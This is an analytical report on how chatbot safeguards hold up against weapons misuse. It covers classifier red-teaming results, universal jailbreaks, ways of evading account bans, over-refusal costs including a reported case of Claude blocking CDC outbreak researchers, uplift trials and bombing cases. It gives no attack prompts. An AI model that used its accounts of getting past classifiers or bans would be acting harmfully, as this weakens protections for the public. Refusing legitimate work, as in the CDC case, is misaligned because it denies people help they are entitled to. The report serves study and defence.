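One report seemed to succeed on all ten questions. The cause was an error in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

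Anthropic then built a more permissive version that covered only chemical weapons and tested it with about 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers, according to Anthropic's post on *Constitutional Classifiers*.

Anthropic measured the 86% only on prompts that had worked against a model without refusal training, so it does not show that most jailbreaks worked on Claude at the time. Anthropic also tested an unfiltered random sample of the human participants' requests from the earlier challenge. On that sample, the success rate was 14% with trained refusals alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The classifiers removed about 95% of the successes in both tests, even though the starting rates were far apart. Refusal training by itself had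 removed very few successes from the random sample, since a model without it gave harmful answers to only 16% of the requests. Many participants had probably changed their questions so much that a full answer was no longer harmful.

The more permissive version of the classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it increased the share refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic noted that the increase was not statistically significant. But 5,000 conversations were too few to measure such a small increase well, so the result doesn't rule out an effect on honest users.

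In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of this system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of attempts. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn that. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have fixed weaknesses and investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers. But real attackers have more than a week, and only one of them needs to find a universal jailbreak and share it for others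 to use it.

### The 2026 version

Anthropic found in further testing that its separate classifiers could miss answers that look harmless alone but are recognisably harmful when read with the request that produced them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor system, in which a single "exchange classifier" reads the request and answer together. This improved detection but increased the classifiers' computation by 50%.

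Anthropic reduced the computing required by checking in two stages. A simple first check covers all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, so a false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing but doesn't cause a refusal. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the chatbot's model has already calculated while writing its answer. The probe needs almost no extra computing and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The system then combines the probe's score with the stronger classifier's score.

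Anthropic also found that the probe's scores correlated less with the stronger classifier's scores than another ordinary classifier's did. The probe and the stronger classifier are therefore less likely to make the same mistakes, so using a probe improves accuracy as well as saving computation.

Paid attackers tested four versions, each with eight CBRN questions. Anthropic counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got more than five answers that were at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's.

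| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Refusals per million ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 380 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 360 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 500 |

The final version had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability, which is very little evidence. If the final version were no better than the first, 198,000 attempts would still yield at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions, the rewards and the guarded model between some rounds. The results are good evidence that the final version is not much worse than the others, but much weaker evidence that it is the strongest.

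Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,736 hours of testing. The paid attackers had not found one for the plain two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Someone could still find one for the final version too.

The saving in computing is clear, but the size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic puts the added computing at roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% in 2025. It also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.05% figure comes from running the final version silently on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when Anthropic rebuilt the older design for the comparison in the table, that design refused only 0.073% of requests, which would make the drop about a third.

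Classifiers may also help by forcing attackers to write requests so contorted that the model answers badly. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would score 25%, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%. It scored 32% and 49% under two attacks of the kind that had defeated the older classifiers. Anthropic doesn't rely on this effect, because the wide difference between those two scores suggests that someone could find another attack that reduces accuracy less.

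### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested safeguards from several companies, measuring how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts needed only 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for the first system, because an attack that was already public worked on it. They needed more than 7 hours for the second and had to develop a new attack.

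The institute describes this as a 40-fold difference in effort. If each of the two times comes from one attempt, and the chance of success was the same in every minute, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio would run from about 1 to 1,600. The institute's account of what its experts had to do is therefore better evidence of progress than the ratio. The institute doesn't name the systems, so we can't tell from the comparison whether one company improved or two companies differ.

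The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Having to spend seven hours developing one would probably stop someone acting on impulse, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer. A determined group with the right skills could easily spare a day. The times measure only how long it takes to get a model to comply, not whether its answers are accurate or a novice could use them.

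The UK AI Security Institute's list of posts up to late October 2026 includes no announcement of newer times for finding jailbreaks for biological misuse. In February 2026, however, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If computers can do most of the searching, hours of expert work will become a poorer measure of what an attack requires, and an estimate in money, like FAR.AI's, may be more useful.

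More capable models do not automatically have stronger safeguards. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. The institute attributes most of the progress to the effort companies put into building and testing defences, so without that effort a company's next model is unlikely to be much safer.

### Which weapons the strongest safeguards cover

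That effort has focused mainly on biological misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported that his team took about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreaking recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. FAR.AI's tests showed a similar imbalance in Grok 4.5, which improved on its predecessor only in biology.

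The classifiers' design helps explain the gap. Anthropic says its classifiers "focus narrowly on specific harms", namely CBRN weapons, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks that get past them. OpenAI has used a similar two-stage system that first checks whether content is about biology, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A request about an illegal gun conversion or an ordinary bomb would normally fall outside both systems, so the model's trained refusals or more general monitoring would have to stop it.

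None of these tests measured firearms or ordinary explosives separately, so the size of the gap for them is unknown. GAO got bomb-making information from both chatbots it asked, which fits the pattern. But Uppaal and colleagues found that models handled weapons more consistently than hazardous substances when the wording changed, so trained refusals may work better for guns than the lack of a special classifier suggests.

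Starting with biological and chemical weapons makes sense because they could kill far more people and detailed questions about making them have fewer innocent explanations. The institute notes that subjects with fewer benign uses may be easier to safeguard without harming legitimate users. A firearms classifier would have to distinguish questions about illegal work from the many asked by lawful owners and gunsmiths.

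Wider coverage has also meant more wrong refusals. When Anthropic applied its improved 2025 method to all CBRN subjects, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, compared with an increase of 0.38 points for chemical weapons alone. But the 2026 system covers CBRN subjects while refusing 0.05%, so the risk of refusing honest users is now a much weaker reason to leave out explosives. Instructions for building an improvised bomb would be a sensible next subject, because few honest users need them. For firearms, a classifier could begin with a narrow list, such as illegal conversions and untraceable guns.

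### Limits that ignore the stated purpose

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced a broader restriction for teenagers, to take effect over the following weeks. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that it covers practical information on weapons and security systems that people could misuse, even without any sign of violent intent. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the restriction applies even if a question "appears harmless". ChatGPT will also give users of all ages less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons and how the attackers got them.

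OpenAI had taken a similar approach in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), which set out principles for users aged 13 to 17. Fox News reported in *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain* that the rules limit violent role play and other content even if the user presents the request as fictional, historical or educational.

Such a rule removes the guesswork that circuitous prompting exploits. If the purpose doesn't affect the answer, the user gains nothing by giving a false one. The system still has to recognise the subject and identify which users are teenagers.

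OpenAI estimates users' ages, and mistakes in both directions matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of users are teenagers, and that the system recognises 90% of them but classes 5% of adults as teenagers. Out of 1,000 users, it would restrict 90 teenagers and 45 adults, and 10 teenagers would keep the adult version. Under the rule, an honest teenager, such as one who hunts or shoots competitively, also has no chance to explain.

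The prosecutors' letters of 3 December 2026 ask for a different safeguard, one that depends on intent but keeps working after the user changes the story. ABC News reported that the prosecutors want a chatbot to switch to a "crisis protocol" if someone expresses interest in firearms and shows violent or suicidal intent, and to stay in it even if the user reframes the conversation or calls it role play. They also want chatbots to refuse to give information on illegally modifying guns, building untraceable ones or buying one without a background check. They ask for human review of high-risk conversations about firearms, referral of serious threats to police or mental-health teams, and published firearm policies with continuing audits.

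The crisis protocol would address a real weakness. If the Mother Jones reporter's earlier messages had triggered it, it would have stayed on when he changed his reason for asking. It would not stop a user who never reveals a violent purpose, and it would do little to stop one who starts again elsewhere.

It could also trap honest users. Suppose a detector wrongly flags violent intent in 0.1% of a crime novelist's messages, and its errors are independent. Over 200 messages, the novelist would have an 18% chance of triggering the protocol at least once, and no explanation would turn it off. The protocol would therefore need either a very accurate trigger or a human reviewer who could end it quickly. The human review that the prosecutors requested could meet the second need, but only if companies hired enough reviewers.

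### Monitoring across conversations and accounts

OpenAI already combines automatic detection with human review. In its April 2026 statement on community safety, OpenAI says that some risks become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several. Its systems look for such patterns, and trained staff examine the flagged account in context. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for a fuller investigation or ban the user, who may appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. The October 2026 changes add milder steps. ChatGPT may end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such chats, CNA reported.

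Monitoring and classifiers support each other. Requests blocked by the classifiers provide much of the evidence that monitoring needs. In Anthropic's final trial, participants made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. An ordinary customer with thousands of blocked requests about nerve agents would stand out, and the company could close the account long before the customer found a jailbreak. Anthropic's trials measured only the classifiers, so the complete service may be safer than their results suggest.

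This advantage shrinks if a suspended user can open a new account. In the earlier example, where a suspension after 20 tries left a user with an 18% chance of success, four more accounts would raise the chance to 63%. OpenAI says that a ban may extend to the user's other accounts and that it may take steps to detect and stop new ones, but it gives no figures on how often this works.

The Mother Jones reporter's second account doesn't show that OpenAI's bans fail, because he reported refusals on the first account, not a ban. To test its bans fairly, OpenAI could ban a group of authorised testers and measure how many got back in, how long they took and how much they could do before the company noticed. Stricter identity checks would probably reduce the number who got back in, but everyone would have less privacy.

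### What over-refusal costs

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests. Because malicious requests are so rare, nearly all of those 500 are probably mistakes. Most users will never encounter one, but the average doesn't show which users do. If 1% of requests concerned chemistry or biology and all the refusals fell among them, 5% of requests on those subjects would be refused, or one in 20.

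Anthropic's results suggest that refusals are somewhat concentrated on scientific questions. In 2025 the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. In 2026 the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, although the final system does not refuse a request based only on the probe's score. Developers should therefore publish refusal rates for working scientists alongside the average. The reported rates count only the classifiers' refusals, so they leave out honest requests that the model itself declines.

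The acceptable rate depends on what the refusals prevent. If each of the 500 users lost ten minutes, the total would be about 83 hours per million requests. That is a small loss if the refusals make a biological weapon harder to build, but it would be hard to justify if they only withhold firearms facts that anyone can find in a published manual.

Some refusals can do much more harm than a ten-minute delay. The Next Web, relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation in July 2026, reported that Claude had blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during an outbreak of hantavirus, a dangerous infection that people usually catch from rodents. Its summary doesn't establish how many requests Claude blocked, whether a classifier was responsible or whether the refusals delayed the response, and one case can't show how often this happens. But refusal rates don't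 reflect differences in harm, because they count a blocked question from an outbreak team the same as one from a curious student.

Verified access, which Wybitul proposes, suits this case much better than loosening the classifier for everyone, because an attacker could ask the same questions as the CDC. A public-health agency is easy to identify, and a developer could agree with the agency on which staff may ask about dangerous pathogens and keep a record of what they ask. The agreement has to be in place before the outbreak. Verification would help less with students, independent researchers and small laboratories. Their honest questions are just as likely to trigger a classifier, but confirming who they are gives much less assurance that their purpose is legitimate.

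## Are the answers correct, and do they add anything to other sources?

When a chatbot answers a question it should have refused, the danger rises only if the answer is correct, the user can act on it, and the user couldn't have found it as easily elsewhere. An answer can meet any one of these conditions and fail the others. For example, a page from a surgical textbook is correct, but few readers could use it to operate, and any medical library has a copy.

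Research up to late 2026 suggests that the strongest models lose little accuracy when someone gets past their safeguards. Chatbots help novices a great deal with on-screen problems, but they helped much less in the one large laboratory trial. Most of these studies concern biology, and none tested firearms or ordinary explosives.

### Are answers obtained past the safeguards accurate?

Most jailbreak tests don't check whether an answer is correct. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) found that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations, which are fluent answers with false content.

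Measuring accuracy directly is difficult, because few people can judge whether weapon instructions are right and nobody should try them out. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by using harmless questions with known answers, such as school maths. They made models refuse these questions, got past the refusals with eight kinds of jailbreak, and compared the answers with those of the original models. They defined the loss as

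jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy.

Accuracy after the jailbreak counts only questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. If a model normally gets 80% of the questions right, but only 60% of those it answers after a jailbreak, the tax is 25%.

The drop in accuracy under jailbreaks ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and a jailbreak that often got answers did not necessarily get correct ones. In one word problem about shipments, the model showed detailed working but answered 7 kilograms instead of 20. A user who didn't already know the right answer would have had little reason to doubt the wrong one.

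Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones, but they compared only versions of Llama 3.1, which is now old. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a clear difference among newer models. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on multiple-choice science questions, using 28 jailbreaks. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%.

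Most of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, which a model has to decode before it can answer, and the weaker models often failed to decode them. Circuitous prompting uses ordinary language, so the averages probably overstate the loss it causes.

The loss also depended on the task, averaging 21.8% across the models on the questions that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that required the least. In a preliminary test on a longer task, in which the model worked as an agent, the average loss was 40%. A weapon project is more like a long task than a quiz, and small losses compound over many steps. If a model normally gets each step of a ten-step procedure right 90% of the time and a jailbreak reduces this to 83%, the chance of getting all ten steps right falls from 35% to 16%, assuming that errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

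The study's two main limits are that it covers only one company's models and that it assumes accuracy on harmless biology questions is a good guide to accuracy on harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic, but their result is not flattering to the company, because it removes a reason to think a jailbroken Claude would be of little use. They recommend that developers stop relying on a loss of accuracy when arguing that a model is safe. That seems right, since the loss was smallest in the most capable model, whose misuse would matter most.

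### What happened when novices went into a laboratory?

A correct answer may still be useless to someone who lacks the skill to follow it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether chatbots help novices with physical laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots as well as the web, and 76 to use the web alone.

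For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This is no evidence of a benefit and only weak evidence against one, because the result is compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it more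 than two and a half times.

The trial was this imprecise because the work was much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group. Even this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The chatbot group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, so more of its members might have finished if they'd had more time.

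Because so few participants completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that a chatbot multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that chatbots help at all. At that estimate, if 10% of novices would succeed at a task without a chatbot, 14% would succeed with one.

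The researchers' estimate for the whole core sequence is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing 1.4 would wrongly suggest that chatbots nearly triple the chance of completing it. The researchers planned this analysis only after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, though it uses much more of the data.

### Why did the chatbots help so little?

Laboratory work requires practical skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. This may be why both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, since videos can show these techniques.

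Wrong answers were also a large part of the problem. The chatbots often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used them requested materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said the answers often "looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, later analysed the chat transcripts and also found frequent incorrect advice, Homeland Security Newswire reported. They concluded that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier.

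The participants may not have got the best out of the chatbots either. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded an image, though a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. But people who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells, so the amount of use does not explain much.

How long the trial's result remains a good guide depends on which of these explanations matters most. If the main barrier was wrong advice, a more accurate model could remove it within months, whereas the result would hold for longer if people mainly lacked hands-on skill, because better text would help less with that. The transcripts suggest that wrong advice mattered a good deal, so the trial is only limited reassurance.

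### What the laboratory trial can't show

The participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial does not measure what later models can do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. The AI developer Reflection says in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models. Until results from such trials are public, any claim about how much a current chatbot helps in a laboratory is an extrapolation.

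The trial was also easier than a real project in some respects. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Someone working alone would have to obtain everything and then make the steps work together.

The 1.4 figure should not be applied to explosives or firearms, because the trial provides no evidence about them. Keeping cells alive for weeks is very different from machining metal or handling unstable chemicals. Written instructions might matter more for a project with fewer delicate steps, or they might matter less because so much has already been published. Finding out would require separate trials using harmless tasks that call for similar skills.

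The trial measured how useful the models' help was, not how hard it was to get with safeguards in place. The companies' safety classifiers were switched off, and the tasks were not openly about weapons. Someone who had to use circuitous prompting might get slightly worse answers than these participants did, or no answer at all.

### Problems on a screen

Chatbots of the same generation helped novices much more with work they could do entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with chatbots did better than those with only the web on seven of the eight sets of problems. They also did better than experts working without chatbots on three of the four sets for which experts' scores were available.

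Novices' accuracy in the study rose from about 5% without chatbots to a little over 17% with them, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The headline figure of 4.16 times (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is larger because it is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one. The uplift is large, but novices with chatbots still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong.

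The novices also had trouble telling which answers were correct. Most tried to check what the chatbots told them, yet when they said they were 100% confident, they scored only about 45% on average. The chatbots often did better alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices either asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

Zhang and colleagues say that 89.6% of the chatbot users reported little difficulty in obtaining dual-use information despite the safeguards. In their detailed results, however, they say that these users gave no indication of difficulty, so the figure could include people who never mentioned the safeguards. The requests also came from biology tests, and there is less reason to refuse a question phrased like an exam than a request for a weapon. The figure is good evidence that chatbots answer many sensitive biology questions, but weaker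 evidence about how they would respond to an attacker.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares these two trials and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. This is the most natural reading because the models were similar, but the trials also measured success differently. Novices in the laboratory had to complete several difficult tasks, while those working on a screen got credit for each question.

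### Planning an attack

In a larger experiment, researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked 527 non-experts to write attack plans based on fictional scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Most participants had taken at least one relevant college course.

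One group wrote plans with an unreleased AI model from the start, and another used only the web and a search engine. A third group started with the search engine and revised its plans with the model the next day. This design separately tests whether the model helps people create a plan and whether it helps them improve one. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if, on at least one of the experts' measures, it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. They report no uplift above the thresholds in a repeat test after changes to the model's training and content filters.

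The chemical results show why correctness and uplift need separate tests. Experts rated the instruction expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases, yet the model produced no material uplift in them. A model's instruction can be as good as a specialist's and still add little if people can put together a similar plan from a web search.

However, "no material uplift" means only that the results did not meet the standard. Help from a model would not qualify as material if it let people start a plan but not revise one. With roughly 45 people in each group for each type of weapon, the study could also have missed moderate effects. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' scores are predictions.

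A better plan also leaves most of the work undone. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that every step of such a project has to succeed. If there are seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing them all is below 1%. If a chatbot raised the chance to 90% for three of the steps, the overall chance would rise nearly sixfold, from 0.8% to 4.6%. Olvera emphasises how low the total remains, but the rise would matter a great deal if many people tried. The calculation also assumes one attempt at each step, whereas someone with time and money could repeat a step that failed.

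### Could a web search have done the same?

The companies usually respond to alarming tests by saying that the information was already public. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say that such answers reflect published material and do not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. Anthropic's objection that GAO's covert test made no comparison with other sources rests on the same idea.

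Some of the best experiments support the view that chatbots add little to other sources. An early RAND study, which Gupta and colleagues describe, randomly assigned teams to plan a biological attack with or without a chatbot. It found no significant difference in how viable the plans were, though it had only 15 teams and used models from 2023. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory study, people with only the web did about as well on the core tasks as people with chatbots.

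Public information can still be hard to use. Suppose a washing machine stops draining, and its owner finds five forum posts that each recommend a different repair. The right repair is public, but the owner has to work out which post applies to that machine and notice if a step is missing. An experienced repairer could do this in minutes, and a chatbot may be able to do it for someone with no experience. The same abilities could help someone with a dangerous project. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a synthesised answer and searching for the pieces oneself.

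A search engine also depends on the user knowing what to look for. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tests chatbots for AI companies, said that one of them answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask", SFist reported. His experience shows that a chatbot can volunteer ideas that are new even to a specialist, but not that a novice could tell the good ideas from the bad, as Relman presumably could.

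Some practical knowledge is hard to find by searching. In April 2025, researchers from SecureBio and other organisations published a test on problems that arise in virology laboratories. They chose questions that a web search would not readily answer. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, virologists scored an average of 22.1% in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The virologists could use the web but had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have found more answers with more time. Hindustan Times reported that more recent models have scored 55% to 61%.

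Those scores measure how well the model answers by itself, and novices using it do worse. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with chatbots scored about 28% on the same test. This was slightly better than the experts and far better than the 5% novices scored with the web alone, but well below o3's score on its own.

Chatbots helped on every set of problems in that study except one, for which the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. On that set, the web-only group scored 0.58 out of 1 and the chatbot group 0.53, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed the need to search the literature, where a chatbot would have helped most. This explanation is uncertain because they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If it is correct, both sides are partly right, because the information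 was public but the novices still needed help to find it.

The comparison with a web search is also becoming artificial. To keep their control groups free of AI, both Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues had to exclude the AI-written summaries that search engines now show by default. Future studies may therefore need several baselines. Reflection, for instance, compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, to estimate how much risk releasing Beam would add. That comparison is sensible for a developer deciding whether to release a model, but it would show little difference if both models provided a lot of uplift over books and websites.

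### Altered open-weight models

An open-weight model with its refusals removed makes circuitous prompting unnecessary. WXXI News reported that removing them now takes little time or expertise, though it used to require both.

These models may also give better answers than a jailbroken chatbot of the same ability. Nikolić and colleagues found that retraining a model to stop refusing largely preserved its accuracy, whereas some jailbreaks greatly reduced it. The main drawback for an attacker is that the best open-weight models are somewhat less than a year behind the best closed ones.

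A gap of that size makes the 2025 experiments more relevant to open-weight models than their age suggests. If the gap holds for biology, people could by mid-2026 download models about as capable as those Hong's and Zhang's participants used. Anyone who could run such a model could then get help at that level, with its many errors, however reliably ChatGPT or Claude refused.

Safeguards on commercial chatbots still have some use. They withhold the strongest models' help until altered models catch up, which matters most when a new model can do something that older ones could not. They also stop people who don't know about altered models, can't run a large one, or wouldn't bother. Nobody knows how many would-be attackers fall into these groups.

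Altered models also have legitimate uses, such as helping police simulate attacks and security researchers study cybercrime. The developer of a program for removing refusals told NPR, in a report carried by WXXI, that an AI model is a tool like a search engine. He also objected to a few companies deciding what everyone else may ask. His argument is stronger for controversial opinions than for instructions that could lead to mass deaths, but a model without refusals provides both.

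WXXI describes two main ways to reduce the risk. Developers can leave material about biological weapons out of the training data, which early research suggests makes harmful answers less common. Unlike refusal training, this can't be undone just by removing the model's refusals, because the model never had the knowledge. Hosting sites can also restrict models made for harmful purposes, but copies that people have already downloaded would remain in use. The International AI Safety Report warns that features useful in medicine or research can also serve harmful ends.

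### An AI model for designing guns

In October 2026 Cody Wilson, an American gun-rights activist, presented a 3D-printed handgun he called "the first AI-made gun". Tom's Hardware's *Gun-rights activist unveils world's first 'AI-made' 3D-printed firearm*, citing The Verge, says he used a custom model trained on a large online library of gun files. Wilson became known more than a decade earlier for the first 3D-printed firearm.

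The safeguards on commercial chatbots don't apply to a model built to design guns. Someone with the right data and enough skill can build one instead of persuading a general model to help.

It is less clear how much the AI contributed. The claims are Wilson's own, and the new gun closely resembles the single-shot one he made before such models existed. If a model trained on a library of existing designs produces a similar one, that isn't evidence that it can do more than the library. A fair test would compare what novices could design with the model and with the library alone. Researchers could assess the designs by computer simulation, without anyone making a gun.

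### Online gun files

Computer files for 3D-printing guns are an older alternative to asking a chatbot. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, have sued two organisations, accusing them of illegally distributing code for 3D-printing untraceable guns, along with parts that convert firearms into machine guns. *Ghost Gun Crackdown*, the California Attorney General's Office's press release announcing the case, says the defendants also provide step-by-step instructions that people who could not pass a background check can use. These are allegations, and a court would have to decide whether they are true and whether the distribution was illegal.

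If the allegations are right, a chatbot's written answer about printing a gun would often add little to what is already online. According to the press release, the defendants let designers test their work and submit it for approval. A chatbot's answer has had no such check, so it may be less complete and less reliable. A chatbot could still add something by explaining the instructions or helping a beginner correct a mistake, but none of the trials measured this for firearms.

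If California's lawsuit made the files much harder to find, a chatbot that gave out the same information would provide more uplift than it does now, even if its answers didn't change. Chatbot refusals and limits on the files therefore work best together, because each is less effective while people can still get the information from the other source.

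## Have people used chatbots to make weapons?

Police and prosecutors have linked chatbots to several homemade bombs since January 2025, but nobody has shown that any of these bombs depended on a chatbot's answers. Most of the people involved had other help, such as military experience or an accomplice. The authorities have also rarely said publicly whether the chatbot first refused or the user disguised the request, so most of these cases are weak evidence about circuitous prompting.

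### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the blast, which slightly injured seven bystanders. Six days later the local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said police had "clear evidence" that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack, according to ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025).

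Livelsberger asked about making a device: how much explosive he would need, where to buy materials and what would set off the explosives. To plan the attack, he also looked into buying a phone without identifying himself, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. McMahill knew of no earlier case on US soil of someone using ChatGPT to help build a particular device.

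OpenAI said ChatGPT had given information "already publicly available on the internet" and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. ChatGPT evidently answered at least some of Livelsberger's questions. In the remarks that the two broadcasters quote, police do not say whether it refused others or whether he gave an innocent reason for asking. He may not have needed to give one when asking where to buy something legal.

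The evidence doesn't show that AI changed this attack, though McMahill called its use a "game changer". As a special forces soldier, the attacker probably knew more about explosives than most people, and could have looked up the rest. At the time of the briefing, investigators had not established what set off the explosion, so they could hardly tell whether ChatGPT's answer on that point had helped.

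Earlier the same day, an attacker in New Orleans killed 14 people, but his explosives did not detonate. Riddle reports in *Mo. man charged after bomb-making tutorials were allegedly used in 2025* that investigators believe the attacker downloaded bomb-making videos that a Missouri man had allegedly shared on social media. The case shows that attackers can still get instructions without a chatbot, though one failure isn't enough to conclude that videos are worse than chatbots.

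### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him, injured other people and destroyed the clinic's building. Records from an AI chat application show that he had researched how to make powerful explosions, according to the Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, which summarises an FBI affidavit. The department does not name the application.

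Bartkus asked these questions in January, almost four months before the bombing. Three days later, Daniel Park came to stay with him for two weeks. Prosecutors accused Park of supplying large quantities of a chemical used in explosives, and relatives told investigators that the two men had been "running experiments" in the garage. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that Park had started buying the chemical in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In Park's home, investigators also found handwritten notes about explosives.

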